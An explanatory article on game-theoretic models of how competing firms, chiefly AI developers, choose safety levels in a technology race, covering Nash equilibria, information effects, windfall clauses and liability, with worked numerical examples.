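# Stable Equilibria of Safety Investment in Races Between Firms

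## Firms, safety levels and payoffs in a race

In a technology race, a firm's chance of winning a prize depends on how fast it moves relative to its rivals. Economists have modelled such races since the late 1970s, at first with patents as the prize. With some technologies, haste can also cause a disaster, and a firm must give up speed or resources to guard against one. Its safety level is how much it gives up. A set of safety levels, one for each firm, is an equilibrium if no firm would gain by changing its own level while the others kept theirs. The equilibrium is stable if firms return to it after a small disturbance, under a stated rule for how they adjust.

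Most recent models of risky races are about companies developing advanced AI, and the disaster is usually a loss of control over it, but little of the mathematics is specific to AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model designed for AI but notes that it also suits other races in which reaching the goal first brings a large advantage.

### Players, choices and payoffs

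Game theory describes a race by its players, the choices open to each of them, and the payoff each player receives under every combination of choices. Here the players are firms, and each firm chooses a safety level. Each firm tries to maximise its payoff, which is its expected gain, counting the prize, any profit along the way and any disaster. The expected gain is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a 50% chance of a prize worth 100 has an expected value of 50.

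Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, write out a payoff with most of the usual parts in it. They set the prize at 1. In slightly simplified notation, a firm's payoff is

payoff = σq − (1 − σ)L − C

where σ is the probability that no disaster happens, q is the firm's chance of winning, L is what a disaster would cost the firm, and C is what it spends on safety and performance together. Take a firm with σ = 0.9, q = 0.5, L = 2 and C = 0.1. Its payoff is 0.45 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.15. Suppose it now shifts some spending from safety to speed, so that q rises to 0.6 and σ falls to 0.85. The payoff drops to 0.11. Had a disaster cost the firm only 0.5, the same shift would have raised the payoff from 0.30 to 0.335 (author's calculation, with invented numbers). So whether cutting safety pays can turn entirely on how much of the damage the firm expects to feel.

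Models differ on how a firm's speed determines its payoff. Jensen and colleagues give each firm a chance of winning equal to its share of total performance, so a firm with three times the performance of its only rival has a 75% chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues give the whole prize to the firm with the highest score. In other models, the race has no finishing line, and each firm earns a stream of profit that grows as its own technology improves and shrinks as its rival's improves.

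### Disaster risk and time

A shared disaster harms every firm, whoever caused it, so a firm can't protect itself by staying out of the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies a race of this kind towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would affect firms "whether they're in the market or not".

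A private disaster harms only the firm that took the risk. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) used private disasters in the laboratory game they describe in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. A safe move took a player forward 1 step and an unsafe move 1.5 steps, but each unsafe move raised that player's own chance of a setback if it won or tied.

When a disaster is shared, part of the risk a firm creates falls on others, and a firm choosing for itself ignores that part because it weighs only its own losses. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calls this part the hazard externality. In his main case, three AI labs have equal stakes and a catastrophe at any one of them wipes out all three stakes, so each lab, deciding alone, weighs about a third of the loss that its haste might cause the group.

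Jensen and colleagues consider two versions of the race. In one, any firm can cause the disaster, so a careless loser can ruin everyone even if the winner is careful. In the other, only the winner can cause it. If two firms each have a 90% chance of causing no harm, the chance that nothing goes wrong is 81% in the first version and 90% in the second (author's calculation).

Models that follow a race through time need a rate of danger as well as a total. The hazard is the rate at which a disaster arrives, given that none has happened yet. In Gan's example, the hazard is 1% a month for a year. The monthly figures add up to 12%, but the probability of disaster is only about 11%, because a disaster can strike in a given month only if none struck earlier. The gap between the accumulated hazard and the probability widens as the danger grows. In Gan's baseline scenario, the accumulated hazard is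 about 1.39, which is too large to be a probability and corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe.

Time also brings in discounting, the practice of counting a later gain for less than an equal gain today. Gan assumes a discount rate of 0.25% a month, at which 100 received in a year is worth about 97 now. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, put discounting and hazard into one formula:

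payoff = ∫ e^(−rt − Λ(t)) π(t) dt

Here π(t) is the firm's profit at time t, r is the discount rate, and Λ(t) is the hazard accumulated up to t. The formula adds up profit over all future dates, reducing each date's profit for the delay and for the chance that a disaster comes first. Both reductions appear in the same exponent, so for a firm that cares only about profit, a higher hazard rate has the same effect as a higher discount rate. If profit and the hazard rate are constant, the expression simplifies to π divided by the sum of r and the hazard rate. A firm earning 1 a month at Gan's discount rate is then worth 400 with no hazard and 80 with a hazard rate of 1% a month (author's calculation).

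Many payoffs of this sort include only the firm's own gains and losses. They deliberately leave out harm to customers, bystanders or later generations, because the models are meant to show what self-interested firms would do. A firm that cared about such harm would have more reason for restraint than these payoffs imply.

### How models measure the safety level

Modellers have used "safety level" to mean quite different quantities, and a result about one does not automatically apply to another.

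Armstrong and colleagues define a firm's safety level, s, as the probability that its technology works without disaster if that firm wins. It runs from 0, no precautions at all, to 1, total safety. A firm's score in the race is its capability minus s, so safety counts against it. This makes the trade-off simple but leaves out a good deal. Safety takes no money and only lowers a firm's position in the race, and capability comes from chance rather than investment. Each firm chooses once, so it can't respond to a rival's choice or improve its precautions as people learn. The measure also rules out precautions that make a product both safer and better. Jensen and colleagues allow for these, giving the example of self-driving cars, since few people would buy one that performed well but crashed often.

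Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues measure safety by the resources a firm devotes to it. Each firm divides a limited stock of resources between speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but slows arrival. This is probably the closest of the available measures to what companies promise in public. OpenAI, for instance, pledged in 2023 that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to research on keeping superintelligent systems under control.

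But a share of resources is an input, and the safety it produces can vary, as Jensen and colleagues allow. In one of their illustrations, safety grows with the square root of the computing power devoted to it, so quadrupling the computing power only doubles safety. Higher performance can further increase the computing power needed for each unit of safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research, and that honest safety research can advance capability as a by-product. He also includes the computing power used to serve paying customers, which a simple split between speed and safety omits. In his reference case, customers take 45%, capability research 50% and safety research 5%. A lab could then double its safety share by taking computing power from customers, without slowing its capability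 research.

A third approach treats safety as a choice of pace. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or public preparedness, advances steadily on its own. There is no hazard while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, the hazard is positive and never falls as the gap between them grows. Pacing means developing no faster than the threshold moves.

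This version leaves out safety spending, so neither firm can push the threshold forward by hiring researchers; it can only wait. Development has no direct cost, so a pause saves no money. The benefit of waiting depends on the assumption that someone is making progress on safety in the meantime. In Gan's model, a dangerous system already in use adds risk every month, so without such progress a slowdown can only prolong the exposure. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm instead chooses when to stop developing for good, and the danger ends once both have stopped. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study how long a firm waits before it deploys what it has built.

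### A two-firm example

The simplest case in *Racing to the Precipice* has two firms, A and B, and can be worked by hand. Each firm picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. Each then independently draws a capability between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The firm with the higher value of capability minus safety wins. The winner succeeds with probability s, its own safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A firm receives 1 if it wins and succeeds, and 0 otherwise.

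Neither firm knows its own capability or its rival's when it chooses its safety level. Armstrong and colleagues defended this assumption by arguing that AI research teams of their day had a fair idea of their resources and knowledge but very little idea of how hard the problem would be.

The payoff of 0 for losing is a stronger assumption. In the paper, a firm whose rival succeeds receives 1 − e, where e is called enmity. At e = 0, a firm does not mind who wins. The example uses e = 1, the maximum the paper considers, which makes a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Real firms may well prefer a rival's success to a disaster, perhaps because, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) suggests, a disaster threatens the wider economy they depend on. In the example, the loser gets 0 whether the winner succeeds or causes a disaster, so a firm minds a disaster only in the races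 it wins.

To find A's payoff, let d be B's safety level minus A's own. A positive d means that A has taken fewer precautions and enjoys a head start of that size. A wins whenever its capability plus d exceeds B's capability. Picture the two capabilities as a point that lands anywhere in a square with sides of length 1. If d is positive, A loses only when the point falls in a triangular corner whose two short sides measure 1 − d, and the area of that corner is (1 − d)²/2. If d is negative, A wins only in the opposite corner, whose short sides measure 1 + d. Hence

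A's chance of winning = 1 − (1 − d)²/2 if d is at least 0, and (1 + d)²/2 if d is negative

A's payoff = A's safety level × A's chance of winning

B's payoff is derived in the same way, with the sign of d reversed. A firm that takes no precautions while its rival is fully careful has d = 1 and is certain to win, but its payoff is 0 because its project is certain to end in disaster.

Some pairs of safety levels give these results (author's calculations):

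| Safety level of A, of B | A's chance of winning | Payoff to A | Payoff to B | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.408 | 0.256 | 0.336 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In every row, the two payoffs and the chance of disaster add up to 1, because each race ends with A succeeding, B succeeding or a disaster. Lowering the chance of disaster therefore raises the firms' combined payoff, but it does not necessarily raise each firm's payoff. In the middle row, the less careful firm does much better than the more careful one.

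Two firms at s = 1 each expect 0.5, while two firms at s = 0.5 each expect 0.25 and face even odds of a disaster. If the firms could choose a row of the table together, they would choose s = 1, but each firm sets only its own safety level. Would a firm at 1 stay there if its rival was also at 1? Would a firm at 0.5 have any reason to move if its rival was also at 0.5?

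## Nash equilibrium and the test of profitable deviation

If both firms are at 1, either can gain by lowering its safety level alone. If B stays at 1 and A picks s, A's head start is 1 − s, so A wins with probability 1 − s²/2 and its payoff is s − s³/2. This is highest at s = √(2/3), about 0.82, where A expects 0.544 instead of the 0.5 it gets at full safety. A runs an 18% risk of spoiling its own victory, but it wins two races in three instead of one in two.

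A firm with a safety level of 0.5 has no profitable deviation when its rival is also at 0.5. If it cuts its level to 0.4, it wins 59.5% of the time, but only 40% of those wins succeed, so its payoff falls from 0.25 to 0.238. If it raises its level to 0.6, 60% of its wins succeed, but it wins only 40.5% of the time, so its payoff falls to 0.243.

Each of these moves is a unilateral deviation, in which one firm changes its choice while all others keep theirs. A firm's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. The table gives A's payoff against three possible rivals (author's calculations).

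| A's safety level | B at 0 | B at 0.5 | B at 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 0.074 | 0.216 | 0.312 |
| 0.4 | 0.072 | 0.238 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.250 | 0.438 |
| 0.6 | 0.048 | 0.243 | 0.492 |
| 0.82 | 0.013 | 0.190 | 0.544 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.500 |

A's best response is the highest entry in each column: about 0.33 to a rival at 0, 0.5 to a rival at 0.5, and 0.82 to a rival at 1.

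### The definition

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which every firm's choice is a best response to the others'. In symbols, the levels s₁*, …, sₙ* are an equilibrium if, for every firm i and every level sᵢ it could choose instead,

payoff to i from sᵢ*, others at their starred levels ≥ payoff to i from sᵢ, others at their starred levels

A single profitable deviation is enough to show that a set of choices is not an equilibrium, but proving that it is one requires checking that none of the deviations open to any firm is profitable.

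In 1838 the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot studied a duopoly, a market with two sellers, in which each seller chose how much to produce and total output determined the price. Gul, an economist at Princeton, points out that Cournot computed what economists would now call the Nash equilibrium of this game. If the price is 1 minus total output and production costs nothing, each firm produces 1/3 in equilibrium and earns 1/9, or about 0.111. Neither can earn more by changing its output alone. If each produced 1/4, each would earn 0.125, but either could then earn 0.141 by expanding to 3/8 (author's calculation). Firms can therefore miss an outcome they would both prefer even when the market involves no danger.

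Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, extended the idea to any number of players with any payoffs, as long as each player has a finite list of options. A list of strategies, one per player, "counters" another such list if each player's strategy in the first is the best available against the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium point is a list that counters itself. In the two-firm race, 0.82 for both firms counters 1 for both, and 0.5 for both counters itself.

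In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may choose at random between their options. He also showed that at least one equilibrium is symmetric, meaning that interchangeable players use the same strategy. These theorems don't cover the race as it stands, because a safety level can take any value between 0 and 1 and the game is therefore not finite. Modellers usually find its equilibrium by direct calculation. In the two-firm example, the only equilibrium is for each firm to choose a safety level of 0.5 (author's calculation).

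### What an equilibrium is not

An equilibrium need not be the best joint outcome, which is the set of choices with the highest combined payoff. In the example, the best joint outcome is for each firm to invest 1 in safety, but either firm would then gain by cutting its own investment.

An equilibrium does not require a dominant choice, meaning one that is best whatever the rivals do. Neither firm has one here, since A's best response ranges from 0.33 to 0.82 depending on B. But A's payoff is higher at 0.82 than at 1 in every column of the table and for every level of B in between (author's calculation). Nash called an option dominated if another option does better against everything the others could do, and he noted that no equilibrium can contain a dominated option. So neither firm is fully safe in any equilibrium of the example, and A can know this without guessing what B will do.

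An equilibrium is strict if any player who deviates alone does worse. The equilibrium at 0.5 is strict. Nash gives a game in which two players each receive 1 if both choose their first option and 0 otherwise. Both choosing their second option is an equilibrium, but not a strict one, because a player who switches alone still receives 0. Nash described this equilibrium as an example of instability.

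All these definitions consider one player at a time. Nash's theory assumes that players act without collaboration or communication, but firms can talk to one another. In 1959 the game theorist Robert Aumann proposed a more demanding concept, the strong equilibrium, in which no group of players can change their choices together so that every member gains. The race has no strong equilibrium, because the only candidate is 0.5 each, and both firms would gain by moving to 1 together.

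This is arguably too demanding, because the firms' joint move would not last. Once both were at 1, each would want to cut to 0.82. In 1987, Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston proposed counting a joint deviation only if the members of the group that makes it would have no reason to deviate again afterwards. They called an equilibrium that passes this test coalition-proof. With two firms, a joint deviation can last only if it leads to another Nash equilibrium, and there isn't one, so 0.5 each is coalition-proof. The firms could agree on 1 each, but they would need something outside the game, such as an enforceable contract, to hold them to it.

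### The equilibrium with any number of firms

Armstrong and colleagues solve the race for n firms, any enmity e, and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and µ, where µ measures how much capability matters compared with caution. A firm that drops all its precautions gains a lead equal to the whole range of capabilities when µ = 1, but only a tenth of that range when µ = 10.

When all n firms are at the same level s, each wins with probability 1/n. If one firm cuts its level by a tiny amount ε, this turns a loss into a win only if the firm's capability would otherwise fall short of its best rival's by less than ε. The probability of this is about ε/µ, wherever the best rival's capability lies and however many rivals there are.

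In those extra races the firm now expects s. It would otherwise have expected (1 − e)s, because the winning rival would have succeeded with probability s and a rival's success is worth 1 − e. The gain is es per race, so

expected gain from the cut = ε × es/µ

The cost comes from the races that the firm would have won anyway. These are 1/n of all races, and in each of them success is now less likely by ε, so

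expected cost of the cut = ε × 1/n

Everything else is of the order of ε² and vanishes for small cuts. If es/µ is greater than 1/n, a small cut pays. If it is less, a small increase pays. Neither pays only when the two are equal, which gives

s = µ/(en)

When µ is at least as large as en, the formula gives 1 or more. Safety can't exceed 1, and a firm that cuts it from 1 loses at least as much as it gains, so all firms choose s = 1. When µ is smaller than en, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

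With n = 2, e = 1 and µ = 1, the formula gives a safety level of 0.5, as in the running example. Five firms would choose 0.2, for an 80% chance of disaster. Two firms with enmity of only 0.5 would choose full safety, as would two firms with full enmity and µ = 2 (author's calculations). Extra firms reduce safety because each firm is less likely to win, and so has less to lose from winning with low safety. They don't increase the extra chance of winning that a firm gets from a small cut in safety.

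### Large deviations

The equation es/µ = 1/n is a first-order condition, so it covers only tiny changes. A level that satisfies it could still fail the test, because a firm might gain from a large change even though every small one would lower its payoff.

Suppose that in the running example any safety level above 0.3 requires a safety department, which costs the firm 0.1. With both firms at 0.5, each now gets 0.15. A firm that moves alone to 0.4 gets 0.138, and one that moves alone to 0.6 gets 0.143, so the first-order condition still holds. But a firm that drops to 0.3 can close the department, which raises its payoff to 0.204 (author's calculation, with an invented cost). The level 0.5 is therefore no longer an equilibrium, which a check of small deviations alone would miss. Real safety work probably has fixed costs of this kind, so real firms may also gain from large deviations when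 small ones are unprofitable.

Armstrong and colleagues check only the first-order condition, but their result also holds when every possible deviation is considered. If all rivals are at the level given by the formula, a firm's payoff never rises as it moves further from that level in either direction (author's calculation).

### What firms know about capability

The calculation so far assumes that no firm knows any firm's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the race with private information, where each firm knows its own capability but not its rivals', and with public information, where every firm knows everyone's.

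With private information, a firm chooses a rule that assigns a safety level to each capability it might have. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each firm's rule is a best response on average, given the probabilities of its rivals' capabilities. In the two-firm example, each firm sets its safety level at half its capability. To check this, suppose B follows the rule and A has capability x and chooses safety level s. B's score is half its capability, so A wins if B's capability is below 2(x − s). A's payoff is therefore 2s(x − s), which is highest at s = x/2. The more capable firm always wins. Its capability averages 2/3, so its safety level averages 1/3 and the chance of disaster is 67%.

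With public information, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead in capability, and the laggard takes no precautions. If the leader were any more careful, it would lose the race, and if it were less careful, it would add risk without improving its chance of winning. The lead averages 1/3, so the chance of disaster is again 67%. First-order conditions can't be used to find this equilibrium, because a tiny change in safety can move a firm's chance of winning from 1 to 0. The equilibrium isn't strict, because the laggard can't win and gets 0 at any safety level. But if the laggard chose a safety level above 0, the leader would raise its own level too, and the laggard could then win by cutting its safety.

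For two firms with e = 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster (author's calculations):

| Range of capability, µ | No information | Private information | Public information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The risks with private and public information differ at µ = 2 because some leads are then longer than 1. A leader with a lead of 1.5 can't be more than fully safe, so the extra 0.5 doesn't offset the risk in races where the firms are close. As µ grows further, both risks shrink, but the risk with private information shrinks much faster. At µ = 10 it is 1.3%, against 9.7% with public information (author's calculation). This is because a race with private information is dangerous only if every firm has low capability, which soon becomes very unlikely, while a race with public information is dangerous whenever the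 second firm is close behind the first.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that having no information is always safest in their model, but whether private or public information is more dangerous depends on enmity. At e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50% with no information, 78% with private information and 67% with public information (author's calculation). Adding firms increases the danger with no information or public information, but reduces it with private information and a large µ, because the winner is then less likely to have low capability. With private information at µ = 10 and e = 1, going from two firms to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5% (author's calculation).

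All of this relies on the rule that the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace it with a rule that leaves room for luck:

chance that i wins = e^(mkᵢ) / (e^(mkᵢ) + e^(mkⱼ))

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant, not enmity, k is capability minus safety, and m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0, each player has a 50% chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1, a player wins 62% of the time at m = 5 and 99% of the time at m = 50 (author's calculation). As m grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong and colleagues' model. This model's players are states developing a military technology, but their payoffs have the same form, so the mathematics also applies to firms with such payoffs.

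With no information or with private information, more decisive races are always more dangerous, unless there is no risk to begin with. Whether public information is more dangerous than private information also depends on decisiveness, m. At µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous when m is above about 6, and private information is more dangerous below that. When capabilities are public, most of the danger comes from close rivals, who cut corners because a small lead could settle the race. If luck plays a larger part, a small lead is worth less, and both rivals quickly become more careful. A player that knows only that its own capability is low doesn't adjust nearly as much. Disclosing capabilities could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how decisive the race is, which nobody has a good way to measure.

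Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these results with historical cases. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of intercontinental missiles without proving the claim, and the United States, believing itself far behind, quickly built more of its own. By 1961, when American officials learned the truth, the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Their example of a close race in public is Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in October 1957, which the United States followed with its own satellite four months later. I find these cases suggestive at best. Each combination of information and gap has only one case, and the number of missiles a country builds is weak evidence of how many precautions it skipped.

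Their result on who causes the danger is more robust. Suppose a share γ of overall safety depends on the winner's precautions and the rest on the loser's. As γ falls from 1 towards one half, equilibrium safety falls because each player gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. They call this a public-good effect. In the running example with no information, lowering γ from 1 to one half reduces equilibrium safety from 0.5 to 0.25 and raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 75% (author's calculation from their formula).

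### Why firms might play an equilibrium

Myerson (1999), in *Nash Equilibrium and the History of Economic Theory*, ranks Nash's theory among the outstanding intellectual advances of the twentieth century. Mailath (1998), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, is unconvinced by many of the traditional arguments that real players end up in an equilibrium. An equilibrium requires each player to maximise its payoff and to be right about what the others will do, and the second requirement is harder to justify.

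One argument is that players can reason their way to an equilibrium. This works unusually well in the running example. No best response lies outside the range from 0.33 to 0.82, and every level outside it is dominated, so A can assume that B will stay within it. If B assumes the same about A, only levels between about 0.44 and 0.70 remain worth choosing. Another round leaves 0.48 to 0.62, and further rounds converge on 0.5 (author's calculation). But A has to be sure that B is rational, that B believes A is rational, and so on for as many rounds as the argument needs. Both firms must also know the payoffs, which is a demanding assumption when they may disagree about how dangerous the technology is. Mailath notes that in most games such reasoning rules out very little. The best attempts to derive an equilibrium this way assume that players already know each other's expectations, which he considers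 hardly better than assuming the equilibrium itself.

Another argument is that if firms talk beforehand and settle on choices that everyone expects the others to keep to, those choices must form an equilibrium, since otherwise some firm would gain by breaking the deal. Such an agreement needs no outside enforcement. But talking may not create that expectation. Mailath gives the example of a team of workers who each choose high or low effort. If everyone chooses high effort, each gets 5. A worker who chooses low effort gets 3 whatever the others do, and one who chooses high effort when somebody else doesn't gets 0. All high and all low are both equilibria, and the team would probably settle on high effort after a short meeting. Suppose instead that a worker who chooses low effort while the others choose high gets 4. All high is still an equilibrium, but each worker now wants the others to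 choose high effort even if he plans to choose low. He would promise high effort in either case, so the others learn nothing from his promise. Mailath credits this objection to Aumann (1990).

In the race, firm A's payoff rises with firm B's safety level whatever A does, so A has a reason to persuade B to be cautious and to promise the same, even if A intends to cut safety. Firms may also fail to agree when there are several equilibria and each firm prefers a different one.

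Mailath puts most weight on learning. Players have no special insight, but they try things, copy what has worked for others, and drift towards an equilibrium. He concludes that they eventually reach one in a range of settings. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, prove that no adjustment rule meeting a minimal list of conditions leads to Nash equilibrium in every game. The theorem doesn't settle whether firms in a particular race would reach equilibrium, which depends on the payoffs and on how the firms adjust.

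Learning also takes practice and mistakes. Goeree and Holt (1999) report in *Stochastic game theory* that models explain people's choices much better, both at the start and after play has settled, when they don't assume perfect rationality and perfect foresight. Firms can practise on product launches and minor accidents, where a mistake leads to a bad quarter, but a race for a decisive prize happens only once, so nobody can apply what they learn if it ends in disaster.

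## Why raising safety alone can cost a firm

No firm at an equilibrium can gain by raising its safety level alone. This is true by definition, so it doesn't explain why races settle at low levels of safety, or how much a more careful firm would lose. The usual explanation has four premises:

- Safety takes speed or resources.
- Speed wins the prize.
- Much of the harm from haste falls on others.
- Rivals do not slow down enough in return.

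If all four premises are true, a firm that becomes more careful on its own reduces its chance of winning, while most of the benefit goes to other people. But each premise can be false. Customers may pay for safety, firms may agree to share the prize, or the law may make firms pay for the damage they do. A common rule, meaning a limit or standard that binds every firm in the race, makes rivals slow down whether they want to or not.

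### Small and large increases

In the running example, the two firms are in equilibrium when both have a safety level of 0.5. The table shows the results if A raises its level while B stays at 0.5 (author's calculations).

| A's safety level | Payoff to A | Payoff to B | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 50% |
| 0.55 | 0.248 | 0.274 | 47.7% |
| 0.6 | 0.243 | 0.298 | 46.0% |
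| 0.83 | 0.186 | 0.388 | 42.6% |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.438 | 43.75% |

Moving to 0.55 lowers A's payoff by about 0.7% and the chance of disaster by 2.3 percentage points. B gains about 13 times what A loses. But 0.7% of a company worth $100 billion is $700 million, so a small loss in the model may look large to a finance director.

If A moves to full safety, its payoff halves and it achieves little, because it then wins only one race in eight and B wins the rest with its safety still at 0.5. Once A's safety passes 0.83, raising it further makes a disaster more likely, because A's wins are safer but too few to make up for the races it loses to B.

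The small increase is cheap because A's payoff has a smooth peak at 0.5, and the top of a smooth peak is nearly flat. If A raises its level by x, its loss is

0.75x² − 0.5x³

while the chance of disaster falls by x(1 − x)²/2, which is close to x/2 when x is small (author's calculation). Halving a small increase therefore halves the benefit but cuts the cost to about a quarter. The same reasoning applies to any equilibrium where payoffs change smoothly and firms are free to move a little in either direction.

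Fixed costs can break this rule. In the last section's variant, any safety level above 0.3 required a department that cost 0.1. Both firms choosing 0.3 is then an equilibrium, and each expects a payoff of 0.15. If one firm alone raises its safety level to 0.31, it has to open the department, and its expected payoff drops to 0.052 (author's calculation). Public information about capabilities can also break the rule, because a leader that becomes even slightly more careful loses a race it was certain to win.

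A small increase in safety can also put a firm at a disadvantage without reducing the risk. In the model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each player decides how tightly to restrict its own version of a technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but a catastrophe harms everyone if any player's version passes an unknown threshold, so the risk depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions. If all players have equally loose restrictions and one tightens its own, the risk stays the same and that player becomes less likely to win.

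How much less likely the player is to win depends on α, which measures how decisive strength is. A player's chance of winning is proportional to its strength raised to the power α. With two players and α = 30, if one player reduces its strength by 1% for safety, its chance of winning falls from 50% to 43% (author's calculation). Polborn's payoffs have a kink at the equilibrium instead of a flat top, so even a small move away from it noticeably lowers a player's payoff.

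### When customers pay for safety

The premise that safety takes speed or resources is weakest for products that customers would not buy if they were unsafe. Suppose demand for reliable products won back half the speed a firm gave up for safety, so that its score was its capability minus half its safety level. In the running example, this would raise the equilibrium from 0.5 to full safety (author's calculation), even though firms would still give up some speed for safety.

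*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a large language model to several competing businesses, for example travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency bears the cost. Both the supplier and the agencies can pay for extra safety training.

Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A safer model causes fewer accidents, which lowers an agency's costs and lets it expand, partly at its rivals' expense. With two agencies whose services are close substitutes, at 0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1, a cut in one agency's costs is worth about 1.67 times as much to that agency as to the industry (this report's calculation from Tsoy's formulas). The chance to take business from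 a rival therefore encourages care here, whereas in a race it encourages haste.

The supplier has a weaker incentive to invest in safety because its work helps every agency, but it recovers only part of the gain when it bargains over fees. The agencies would collectively be willing to pay for more safety, but they don't when each negotiates separately. More intense competition can also reduce total safety investment because it leaves the agencies with less profit to protect.

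Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that no agency can use the model to drive its rivals out of business. His result therefore supports the idea that markets give firms an incentive to prevent everyday failures such as toxic replies and bad advice. It gives much less reason to expect customers to pay for protection against a disaster that has never happened, since they can't tell from using a product how likely such a disaster is. A customer might also rationally decline to pay for protection that everyone else would share.

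### When firms share the prize

Speed matters less if the loser also does well, which is why both firms in the running example would choose full safety at an enmity of 0.5. In real markets, the first firm seldom wins everything, since customers can switch to a better product later. But a prize can distort decisions even when the winner doesn't take all of it. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models the AI boom as a race in which the winner takes most of the market. Firms in the model invest more than the social returns justify.

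One proposal for sharing the prize is a windfall clause, under which AI firms would promise to donate a large part of any extremely large future profits to good causes. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly for fairness. Bova, Müller and Harack, in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, show that it could also make a race safer.

Suppose both firms in the running example pledge 62.5% of the prize, and each values a donated dollar at 60% of a dollar it keeps. A winner that succeeds keeps 0.375 and values its donation at another 0.375, totaling 0.75. The loser also values the winner's donation at 0.375, instead of getting nothing. Losing is now half as good as winning, which has the same effect as cutting enmity to 0.5. Both firms choose full safety, and each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.5625 (author's calculation).

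The clause works only if the firms care about the causes that receive the money. If neither firm values the donations, the clause shrinks the winner's prize and gives the loser nothing, so safety doesn't change. Any benefit to governments or charities doesn't affect the race.

A firm would also like its rivals to sign while it stays out. Bova and colleagues suggest a contract that takes effect only once every competitor has signed, so each firm chooses between a clause that binds everyone and no clause. They find that firms are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous, because a larger share of an unsafe prize is then worth less than a smaller share of a safe one.

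A firm might want to withdraw from its pledge after learning that it is far ahead. With the pledge described above, a leader would prefer no clause if its lead in capability was more than 0.75, which happens in about one race in sixteen (author's calculation). This fits the conclusion in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that firms would rarely wish to withdraw. Collecting the money is probably the harder problem. A firm with a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings against it, and the losing firms would then have been careful in exchange for money they never received. Firms that expected this would have little reason to change their behaviour.

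### When firms pay for the harm they cause

The argument can hold even when harm doesn't fall on others. In the running example, B gets 0 whenever it loses, so a disaster caused by A takes nothing from B. A's caution helps B only by letting B win more often. Competition for the prize is still enough to make both firms settle at 0.5.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that making a potential catastrophe worse doesn't delay deployment, even if it would also harm the firms' owners and staff, when the same catastrophe term appears in every player's payoff. A firm that expects the same catastrophe whoever goes first has no reason to let its rival go first, so the term cancels out of the condition that determines when each firm deploys.

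This argument assumes that the risk is the same whether or not the firm hurries. If hurrying adds to the risk, the firm gains something by waiting, and it gains more the larger the disaster would be. But it still counts only its own losses, so it might treat the end of the world as a loss equal to the company's value, when the total loss would be far larger.

Liability would add some of the missing harm to the firm's payoff. Suppose that a winner that causes a disaster in the running example must pay damages of L to customers and bystanders. The equilibrium safety level becomes

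s = 0.5 + L/(1 + L)

up to a maximum of 1 (author's calculation). Damages worth a quarter of the prize raise safety from 0.5 to 0.7 and cut the chance of disaster to 30%. Damages equal to the whole prize produce full safety. The firms gain as well: with damages at a quarter of the prize, each expects 0.3125 instead of 0.25, because the threat of a bill restrains its rival too.

Tsoy finds that higher fines for accidents would raise safety investment but reduce profits, and might slow adoption. A minimum safety standard has the same drawback, and a very strict one could drive the supplier out of the market.

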